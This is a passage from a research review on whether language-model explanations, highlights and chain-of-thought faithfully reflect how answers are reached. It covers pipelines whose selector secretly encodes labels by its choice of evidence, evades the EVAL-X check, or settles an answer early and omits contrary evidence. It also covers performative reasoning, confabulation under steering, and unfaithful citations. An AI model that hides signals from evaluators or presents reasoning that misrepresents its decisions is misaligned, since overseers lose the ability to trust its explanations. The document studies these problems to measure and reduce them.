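Jethani and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, to classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let the selector pass only one pixel to the predictor. The system identified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that received whole images. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have been signalling the digit by its choice of pixel.

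To confirm this, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so it could not learn any code from which pixels were visible. Given L2X's single pixels, EVAL-X was right only 11.4 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. When detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, L2X was right 75.0 percent of the time, but EVAL-X, given L2X's selections, was right only 54.0 percent of the time.

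The proof describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find. It also assumes that engineers train the stages together and that the predictor can tell where the pieces came from. An engineer can hide the positions by passing on only the text of the sentences in a standard layout. The stages would then have to build any code out of the words, which is harder because the words differ from report to report. Pipelines that prompt existing language models usually involve no joint training, so this result alone is no reason to expect private codes in them.

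EVAL-X can detect a private code but not a selector that picks text with an obvious meaning. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an experiment that deliberately encoded predictions in highlights by choosing tokens according to how strongly they indicate a label. On a set of film reviews, ten such tokens gave EVAL-X 83.7 percent accuracy, so the test did not flag the highlights as encoded. A dominant selector that passes along "nice" would presumably go undetected for the same reason.

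### Evidence that decides which rule applies

The score also discourages a selector from passing on information that determines how to read the rest of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines what a doctor should look at next. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

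A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of them it received. Passing on the troponin result too would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best-scoring selector leaves it out. A doctor reading the selected evidence would not learn that the prediction depended on the troponin result.

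The same thing could happen with the footbridge. Suppose the report gave two limits for rust, 10 percent for bridges that carry maintenance vehicles and 20 percent for all others, and sentence 5 said which type this bridge was. The hangers have lost 14 percent, so the code's closure requirement depends on the type of bridge. The selector could read sentence 5, then pass on only the inspectors' measurement and the 10 percent limit. If sentence 5 were wrong, the resident could not find the mistake.

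*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) showed that the problem is more general. It defines a switch feature as an input that affects the answer only through the range its value falls in. In one example, an ice cream seller makes sales exactly when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can pass the temperature to the predictor on cold days and omit it on warm ones, and the predictor can learn to treat a missing temperature as a warm day. The system then avoids part of the penalty without making worse predictions. This is a version of the default-class Trojan.

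They proved that such a strategy can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range. For instance, if 70 percent of days are warm, the strategy can omit the temperature 70 percent of the time. The reader would then believe that temperature played no part in most predictions, even though it determined every one.

Ellinson and colleagues' experiments used artificial data in which a switch feature was equally likely to be positive or negative, so their proof implies that a system could leave it out half the time. INVASE, another method that trains both stages together, identified the switch feature as important in about 51 percent of cases, and L2X did so in about 58 percent. Ellinson and colleagues note that their proof shows only that such a strategy exists, not that every system will learn it. A system can also leave out the switch feature more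 than half the time. When they introduced a slight correlation between the inputs, INVASE identified the feature in only 5.9 percent of cases, averaged over one run on each of three datasets.

### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A selector has no label leakage if knowing which parts of the input it selected doesn't change the probability of any label, once the contents of those parts are known. Written out, every possible selection must satisfy

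*p*(label | selected contents) = *p*(label | selected contents, and the selector chose exactly these parts)

In the invented numbers for the film review, "disappointed" on its own makes a negative label 60 percent likely. Knowing that the selector chose the word raises this to 95 percent, so the selector leaks the label. The one-pixel digit classifier is an extreme case, because the selector's choice of pixel almost fully identifies the digit, while the pixel's brightness reveals almost nothing about it.

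The definition of feature leakage is the same, with the contents of the unselected parts in place of the label. Their smallest example has two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector reveals at most one coin:

| Coins | What the selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | the first coin, showing 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | the second coin, showing 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | the second coin, showing 0 | 1 |
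| 0 and 0 | nothing | 0 |

Someone who knows this rule can always work out both coins and the label, even though one coin alone can't determine the sum of two. A reader who doesn't know it would see that the second coin shows 0 but not why the answer is 1.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the contents of the selected parts. To avoid leakage, the footbridge selector would have to pass on sentences 7 and 15 with the same probability for every report that contained those two sentences, regardless of the other 18.

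They used this condition to test existing methods on an artificial problem small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for a given number of inputs. L2X, INVASE, TabNet, and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, so they must have leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from only two of the ten inputs, which is impossible if the predictor uses only their values.

The result for REAL-X is surprising because Jethani and colleagues designed it to prevent signalling. Its predictor learns from random selections, as EVAL-X does, so it cannot learn the selector's code. Ellinson and colleagues report that REAL-X avoids leakage, and in their tests it always identified the switch feature. The two findings seem to conflict because they rest on different measurements. With a predictor trained this way, the selector has no private code to use, but it can still work out an answer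 first and then choose whichever true evidence moves the predictor closest to that answer. Under Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, this is leakage because the choice depends on unselected parts of the input. A check for the switch feature wouldn't detect it. In language-model pipelines, this kind of cherry-picking seems a more likely problem than a private code.

### What can a reader conclude from a highlight?

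Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims someone might make about a highlight. They consider the first six reasonable for a reader to believe and say the last two describe failures. They argue that a selector followed by a predictor guarantees none of the first six, particularly if both have been trained on the task. The table applies each claim to the footbridge.

| | Claim about the marked text | Does isolation guarantee it? | How it could be false |
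|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It supports the decision | Not in the reader's sense | Sentence 2 signals B by its position |
| 2 | The system selected it after making the decision | No | The selector chose sentences 7 and 15 without settling on an answer |
| 3 | It is sufficient for the decision | Only for this answerer | A person couldn't infer B from sentence 2 |
| 4 | The system selected it irrespective of the decision | No | The selector chose sentences 7 and 15 because they would lead to B |
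| 5 | The system selected it before making the decision | Only before the answerer's output | The selector had already taken B from the press notice |
| 6 | It includes all the information behind the decision | No | The press notice is missing |
| 7 | The marking pattern alone is enough for the predictor | Isolation doesn't rule it out | |
| 8 | It provides no explanation at all | Isolation doesn't rule it out | |

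No design could guarantee all six reasonable claims at once, because claim 2 contradicts claims 4 and 5. A more useful test is whether isolation guarantees what Jacovi and Goldberg call evidencing (claims 1 to 3) or summarizing (claims 3 to 6). It guarantees neither, because claim 2 fails whenever the selector isn't dominant, and claims 4 and 6 fail whenever it is.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong for claim 3. The answerer returned B after receiving only the passed text, its prompt and the question, so the passed text was literally sufficient for that answerer. They accept sufficiency in this sense for their own alternative design, in which a model answers from the full text and a later check confirms that the highlight alone gives the same answer. A selector followed by a predictor passes such a check automatically. But a resident who thinks sentences 7 and 15 are sufficient for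 B presumably means that a reasonable person would infer B from them, and isolating the answerer doesn't guarantee that.

They also allow that a selector could satisfy the summarizing claims if it truly summarizes and has no access to the task, though in 2021 they wrote that no existing model had this property. It would be hard to achieve for the footbridge, because a selector without access to the question would have no basis for choosing sentences about rust over sentences about the cost of the inspection. It would have to pass on a general summary, which might not cover what the resident asked.

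### Relevance depends on the possible answers

Defenders of these pipelines reasonably reply that a selector can't do its job without taking the answers into account. Sentence 7 is relevant because it makes rust a more likely reason for the closure. A selector that couldn't identify which sentences favored which options couldn't tell evidence from padding. Similarly, a lawyer who searches a file for evidence about why a bridge closed will usually have a good idea of the answer by the time she finds the right pages, and nobody would call the pages a sham because of that.

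The formal definition of leakage supports this reply, because it leads to odd requirements. Suppose a selector must pass on exactly one sentence, and any combination of sentences can occur in a report. To avoid leakage, each sentence's probability of being passed on may depend only on what that sentence says. These probabilities must add up to 1 for every report. If rewriting sentence 7 raised its probability, the others would have to fall, but they can't depend on sentence 7. So none of the probabilities can depend on the contents, and the selector has to choose without reading anything. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this a blind selection and acknowledge that it is counterintuitive.

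Their own multi-step method also starts with a blind selection. Each later choice may depend only on the parts already selected, and the selector can't drop anything it has read. This works well for small images, where it is reasonable to start with the same few pixels every time. A selector that searched the bridge report this way might have to read and pass on most of the 20 sentences before it reached the important ones. Zero leakage is therefore the wrong standard for a pipeline that answers questions about documents.

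A selector can use the possible answers in two ways. It can pass on the important sentences that bear on any of the four options, including those that conflict, or it can settle on one option and pass on the sentences that favor it. Both methods depend on the likely answers and count as leakage under the formal definition, but only the first leaves the answerer a decision to make. If the report also contained the sentence "Contractors replaced both worn hangers two weeks before the closure", a selector using the first method would pass it on, and a dominant selector that had settled on B would leave it out.

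The reply shows that some dependence on the answers is legitimate, but it doesn't help the resident tell which type of selector they have. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* concludes that if we can't understand why a system selected a rationale, accepting it at face value is no different from accepting an opaque model's prediction.

This goes too far when the selector passes on whole sentences from a real document. The resident can look up sentences 7 and 15, and they support B however the selector chose them. But the resident can't tell from those two sentences whether the report also contained evidence against B that the selector left out.

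## Do pretrained language models settle answers early when nobody trained them to?

Pretrained models often settle answers early on easy questions. Researchers can frequently predict a model's final answer from its internal state before the model has written any reasoning. On questions that need several steps, the model usually settles the answer as it writes. Each of these experiments studies one model working in one context. They suggest that a selector could settle the answer before it chooses evidence, but they don't show how often selectors in isolated pipelines do.

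### What separate training prevents

Modular pipelines have a good defence against private codes, because a code needs two stages that follow the same convention and neither stage gains by adopting it alone. Suppose the footbridge selector started marking option B by passing on sentence 2. An answerer that had not learned this convention would receive "The bridge opened in 1962" and have to guess. Joint training can produce such a code because one score rewards both stages whenever a signal happens to work. Selection-inference has no shared score, because engineers prompt the modules or, like Creswell and Shanahan, train each one separately.

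The defence is a little weaker if engineers try many prompts for both stages and keep the most accurate pair, since this also rewards the stages together. Comparing a dozen prompts is unlikely to produce a code, but an automatic search over thousands might favor one. Two stages that share weights might also share associations that a reader would miss. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can pass between related models through data that looks unrelated to those traits.

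Separate training does not prevent the dominant selector, because that selector needs no code. It only has to answer questions about documents and find passages that support a claim, and people already ask pretrained models to do both. Whether the footbridge selector settles the answer therefore depends on what models do by default when they read a question.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

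Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects, such as whether a sentence about a football player is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token, at the final colon.

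They then built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations from questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations pointed in that direction.

They report the probe's success as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column of the table shows accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy without it, averaged over the five models.

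| Question | AUC before any reasoning, lowest to highest model | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Does this statement follow from these facts about order? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

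The probe did best on the two subjects where reasoning hardly helped, and worst on logical deduction. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning helped almost as much as in logic but the answers were still fairly predictable in advance.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject, at most 20 percent of answers changed. When they replaced the reasoning with an altered version that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers about anachronisms. The early answer therefore seems to be a default that later text can override.

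A probe like this may detect a property of the question rather than a decision. In one test sentence, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. If the activations encode the anachronism, a probe can predict the answer from them whether or not the model has settled on it. Cox and colleagues make a similar point. They think the probes found general concepts, such as "impossible", and that it is reasonable to call such a concept the answer when the concept is enough to determine the answer. The distinction matters less for a selector. If its activations already encode that rust explains the closure, they contain what it would need to favor the sentences about rust.

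### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affected the answer as well as predicting it. They used activation steering, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, and compared the results with steering along random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the difference was largest for the two biggest models. Random steering also flipped answers, but its effect generally levelled off once about half had flipped, as it would if the model had lost the ability to reason and was guessing between two options.

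The steered models still wrote reasoning, but it often went wrong in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model makes up a fact that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judged a sentence about him plausible. In non-entailment, the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

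Most responses were less clear-cut than these examples. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the responses, and in a random sample of 200 it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger. Some of the flips probably came from general damage to the model. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens that state the answer, which they acknowledge may have pushed some answers directly without changing any earlier belief.

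If a selector writes its evidence freely, there is a serious risk that it will invent the fact required to support its answer. Selecting evidence verbatim removes that risk but still allows one-sided evidence.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Cox and colleagues had much less success with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, which its developer trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. The probe did considerably worse than on the other models in every subject except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. They suggest that such models work out most answers in the reasoning they write.

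Results from larger reasoning models show that this depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer at successive points in the reasoning, using three methods:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The experimenters cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
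- Another model read the text so far and named the answer if the text had reached one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90 percent confident at the first step and never fell below that. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

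On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the reading model rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the datasets was smaller, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

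Larger models also settled answers earlier. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate almost at once for the full DeepSeek-R1. For a 1.5-billion-weight version, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Upgrading the selector to find better evidence may therefore also make it settle more answers while it reads.

On some tasks, models do not seem to settle their answers early. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model they had trained on 12 tasks. One task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. For the 7-billion-weight model, the probability that the probe gave the right answer stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose to 0.97. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes did pick up an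 early signal, but on almost every task they were less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this signal as a rough "gist" and not a plan.

Two experiments that stop a model partway through its reasoning seem at first to contradict each other. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the models kept the answer they gave before any reasoning throughout. Across all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32 percent of queries and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, models had the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5 percent of the problems they eventually solved.

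The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Guessing on a four-option question is right 25 percent of the time, so a figure below 5 percent suggests that the problems had no short list of answers. The footbridge question has four options, and the reason appears outright in one sentence of the report, so it is much closer to the questions on which models settle early.

Even when an answer forms during the reasoning, it may form long before the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often go from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

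Whether the model writes any reasoning also matters. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model decides whether to intervene in a situation. When it reasoned first, a probe on its activations before the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976. In a mode without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same point in the prompt where it had reached 0.664. A selector that returns only sentence labels works like the mode without reasoning, since it writes no reasoning before the first label.

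### A settled answer or the next word?

A probe can also succeed by detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name.

The test used Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Probes read the model's activations at the token just before a wrong candidate first appeared in the reasoning, in cases where the right one had not yet appeared. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6 percent accuracy. Another predicted the final answer from the same activations with 22.1 percent accuracy, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before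 the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7 percent one token before.

The opposite happened with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Before the reasoning mentioned any option, the probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 40 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it was following the model's answer and not just the solution to the question. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the earlier test, so Han and colleagues can't tell which of them reversed the result.

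This objection has limited force against Cox and colleagues, whose probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, when the next words would begin the reasoning rather than state the answer. It is a bigger problem for any probe on a selector. Just before the footbridge selector writes the label of sentence 7, its activations must identify a sentence about rust. A probe for option B could then succeed even if the selector had not compared the four options.

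### Choosing from a list

Two of these research groups also studied choices that look more like the ones a selector makes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues examined whether a model calls a tool, such as a search function, or replies without one in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026). They probed Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. Before the first word of reasoning, the best probe's AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The signal weakened early in the reasoning and returned by the end. The decision it indicated at the start matched the one at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

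With reasoning switched on, steering at the strongest setting flipped between 11 and 79 percent of these decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and which way the steering pushed. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning included the same observation but added that the user might want the volume tool anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

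Datta and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models picked one tool from a list, their choice almost never changed during the reasoning. The models also changed their answers less when writing a search query than on multiple-choice and numeric questions.

Picking a tool from a list resembles picking sentences from a report, and both results suggest that models make such picks very early. But picking sentences early is a problem only if the selector has already settled on an answer and that answer drives the pick. Experiments on tool choice can't test for this, because there is no separate answer behind the pick.

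### Citations chosen after the answer

Systems that answer from retrieved documents come closer, because they produce both an answer and evidence for it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If a model already has "Berlin" stored in its weights as the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, its citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalization.

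The experimenters tested Cohere's Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that was trained for this kind of task. For each question from a set of real search queries, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The experimenters then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. A phrase with no facts around it supports nothing, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words.

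The phrase reappeared in the new answer in 63 to 70 percent of cases. Among those cases, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random one, 57 percent when the model had earlier judged the document relevant without citing it, and 55 percent when the model had earlier cited the document for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than this test can show. They altered the documents, so the figure measures how easily a planted phrase gets a document cited, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A document about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" is also less absurd to cite than a random one, which may explain part of the gap between 12 and 57 percent. The test also can't show that the answer came from the model's weights, since the model may have taken it from the original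 document and then cited every document containing the phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text didn't change how the model reached its answer, and that they studied only one model. The experiment does show that the model often attached citations without checking that the document supported the statement.

Cohere's prompt asks the model to predict which documents are relevant and which to cite before it writes the answer. The model was therefore already following the order of a selection pipeline, though within one context, and still produced the mismatched citations. Isolation would stop the answerer from settling on an answer and then choosing evidence for it, but it would not stop the selector from doing so. The selector could get "Berlin" from its weights and then look for a sentence that contains the word, and the answerer would turn that sentence into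 a correct answer with a correct citation.

### What would count as evidence about a selector

None of these experiments looked inside the selector of an isolated pipeline. Cox, Boppana, Datta, Esakkiraja and their colleagues all studied models that go on to give the answer or make the choice themselves. A selector is asked for evidence instead, so it might process the report differently, perhaps comparing sentences with the question one at a time and never settling on an option. It might also settle on one anyway, because reading a long report for a given question may be much the same computation whatever the prompt asks for at the end.

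A direct test would probe the selector at the end of its prompt, before it writes any label, and check whether the probe predicts the pipeline's final answer better than a classifier that uses only the text of the report and question. If it does, the selector's activations already contain the answer, but this wouldn't show that the answer determined which sentences the selector picked. To test that, the experimenter would have to steer the selector toward another option and check whether it passes on different sentences, and whether the unsteered answerer then changes its answer to match. The options should appear in a different order for each report, so that B sometimes means rust and sometimes repainting. Otherwise, steering toward B might work only by making the selector more sensitive to the word "rust".

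The sentences the selector leaves out would be just as informative. If the selector usually passes on the sentence about contractors replacing the hangers, but drops it whenever the probe indicates B, the early answer is probably filtering the evidence. If the selector passes that sentence on equally often whatever the probe indicates, it may well have an answer in its activations, but the resident and the answerer still receive the evidence against that answer.

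## Does the answering stage use the passed text as a reader would?

Language models often keep their answer when someone edits the intermediate text that should determine it, at least when they can still read the source. Isolating the answering stage prevents it from reading the source, but even if its answer then depends entirely on the passed text, it can use that text in a way no reader would expect, for example by responding to one familiar word or copying the last number.

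The footbridge question is a poor test of whether a model follows an edit. If someone raised the limit in sentence 15 to 20 percent and the answerer still returned B, it might have ignored the edit, or it might have inferred that the council was being cautious. Researchers need tasks in which the edited text allows only one answer.

### Edits with one correct consequence

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Breaking the Chain*. They gave 12 openly available models, with 1.7 to 235 billion weights, tasks in which the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a completed grading rubric, and then an answer. In each task, a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, so every edited structure has exactly one correct answer.

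| Benchmark | Task | Structure the model writes | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | 6 to 8 rubric items marked true or false | Flip a mark |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions about the claim | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Decide whether a statement about a table is true | A query that a program could run on the table | Swap a column or an operator |
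| CRUXEval | Work out what a short Python function returns | The value of every variable at each step | Change a value |

The experimenters let the model write its own structure and answer, edited the structure, and asked for the answer again. They changed correct structures to imply a different answer and replaced incorrect ones with the correct structure. The edited structure appeared in the prompt as though the model had just written it, followed by words such as "Final grade", and the model continued from there. The original input stayed in the prompt, so none of the models were isolated from it.

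One RiceChem question asks why each successive electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Its rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number of items marked true. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave the student a 7. The experimenters then changed one mark, for "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy", from true to false. That left six true items, and the model gave the correct grade of 6. If it had repeated the 7, it would have been relying on something other than the rubric, most likely the student's answer, which was still in the prompt.

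The model could have followed this edit and reached 6 by counting, without using any chemistry or the meaning of any rubric item. The test therefore checks a minimum requirement for using text as a reader would.

For another student, the same model marked four rubric items true but gave a 6. Somov and colleagues say the rubric supports that grade, but under the rule in their prompt it supports a 4. When they substituted the correct rubric, which has two true items, the model followed the rule and gave a 2.

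To score the models, let *m* be the structure, *y* the model's answer and *C* the rule, with *m*′ and *y*′ for the structure and answer after the edit. F_ID is the share of cases in which *C*(*m*) = *y*, meaning that the model's answer agreed with its own structure. F_Strong is the share in which both *C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*′) = *y*′. The difference between them is the share of cases in which the model agreed with its structure until somebody changed it. These are the averages for the 12 models:

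| | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_ID | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| F_Strong | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Somov and colleagues report gaps of about 18 to 23 points on every benchmark except TabFact, including 0.72 against 0.49 on AVeriTeC. Those figures match the averages that exclude the largest model. With all 12 models, the gaps on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval are about 24 points. On CRUXEval, the models' agreement fell by about half after the edit.

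The gap is smaller on TabFact mainly because the models' answers matched their own queries less often to begin with. The answers agreed more often with the edited queries (0.48) than with the ones the models had written (0.29).

A gap between F_ID and F_Strong doesn't prove that a model ignored the edit. Suppose a model always follows the rubric but miscounts one time in five, and its errors before and after the edit are independent. Its F_ID would be 0.80 and its F_Strong 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, a gap of 16 points even though the model never used the source.

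The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues take this to suggest that an edited structure can disturb an answer more easily than repair one. Some of the asymmetry may come from how the cases were sorted, since corrections only happened on problems the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

### Could the models not apply the rule, or did they ignore it?

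Somov and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The models may struggle to work out what the structure implies, or they may bypass the structure and answer from the source. To test this, they moved the calculation out of the model. The model still filled in the rubric, but then wrote a call that passed the marks to a small program as a list of true and false values, and the program's result counted as the answer.

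This nearly removed the gap, which was below 0.03 in most cases across four benchmarks and eight models. The exceptions were mostly small models that had trouble writing a correct call, such as Gemma-2 2B, whose gap on RiceChem was still 0.26. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is unclear because Somov and colleagues give the original gaps there as 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but as 0.41 and 0.17 in their main results.

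They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the difficulty of the calculation. The tool can't establish this by itself, because it removes both the calculation and the opportunity to bypass the structure, since a model that only has to copy a list doesn't write an answer. An engineer could have the code read the marks directly from the rubric, which would make the gap zero by design, but this wouldn't show whether the model had become better at using its own text.

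The difficulty explanation fits the results on RiceChem, where the gap was 36 points for Gemma-2 2B and 10 for Qwen-3 32B, since larger models count more reliably. But on CRUXEval, the gap was 13 points for the smallest Qwen model and 58 for the largest. The largest agreed with its own traces 74 percent of the time and with edited ones only 17 percent of the time. Difficulty can't explain why the strongest model did worst. It probably worked out the function's result from the code, which was still in the prompt.

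In one version of the prompt, Somov and colleagues told the models to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" even when it contradicted their own knowledge. On AVeriTeC, this raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B. The instruction doesn't make the rule easier to apply, so these two models could already apply it but had often gone by the evidence instead. The instruction isn't a dependable remedy, though, because F_Strong on the same benchmark fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for the 235-billion-weight Qwen model.

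Ignoring an edit can also be sensible. In one CRUXEval example, the function adds 1 to its input and returns double the result. For an input of 3, the trace correctly gives the intermediate value as 4, so the function returns 8. The experimenters changed the 4 to a 7, which implies an output of 14. A careful programmer who could see the code would notice that 3 + 1 isn't 7 and answer 8. The test counts that answer as unfaithful. It is a failure for someone who wants to control the system by editing its notes, but it is less clearly a failure of reasoning.

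Training can make models follow edits more often, but not on every dataset. Somov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 8B on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that followed the edited structure over the one that ignored it. F_Strong on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent and the model agreed with its own structures more often (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29. A developer who checked only accuracy and self-consistency would have missed that the model was not following edits more often.

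With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact, from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC and from 40 to 30 percent on CRUXEval, and barely changed on RiceChem. One likely reason is that the program runs the query, so a model can no longer make up for a bad query by reading the right answer from the table.

### Letting a program take the last step

If ordinary code computes the answer, a reader can trace exactly how the answer follows from the text the code received. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) presents a pipeline based on this principle. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a mixture of plain-language comments and a program. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program and returns the answer.

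One of their examples is a short story in which Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model has to translate this into two relations, that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver has a table of family rules, one of which is that a daughter's son is a grandson, so it returns "grandson".

For the footbridge, the translated program might set the loss to 14 and the limit to 10, then test whether the loss exceeds the limit, which gives "true". Changing the limit to 20 would always give "false". A language model in the same position might or might not change its answer, as Somov and colleagues found.

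The solver also made the system much more accurate. When Lyu and colleagues had the model write the program and then predict the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on a set of school mathematics problems, 22.9 on questions about dates and 19.4 on family relationships. The model was OpenAI's Codex, which is several generations old, so the drop would probably be smaller today. The result is further evidence that a model can write a correct procedure and still fail to carry it out.

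The guarantee covers only the solver's step. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque", because nobody can see how the model got from the question to the program. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar pipeline for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Even when that condition is met, the model may have written the program to fit an answer it already had.

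A valid run of a program is also no protection against false statements inside it. On some questions, the model answers the subquestions itself and then writes its answers into the program. One question asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The system correctly returned "true", but one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. When people checked the chains behind correct answers to this type of general-knowledge question, they judged only 66.7 percent fully correct, compared with more than 90 percent for mathematics. (Lyu and colleagues estimate that 8.3 percent of the rejections there were themselves mistakes.)

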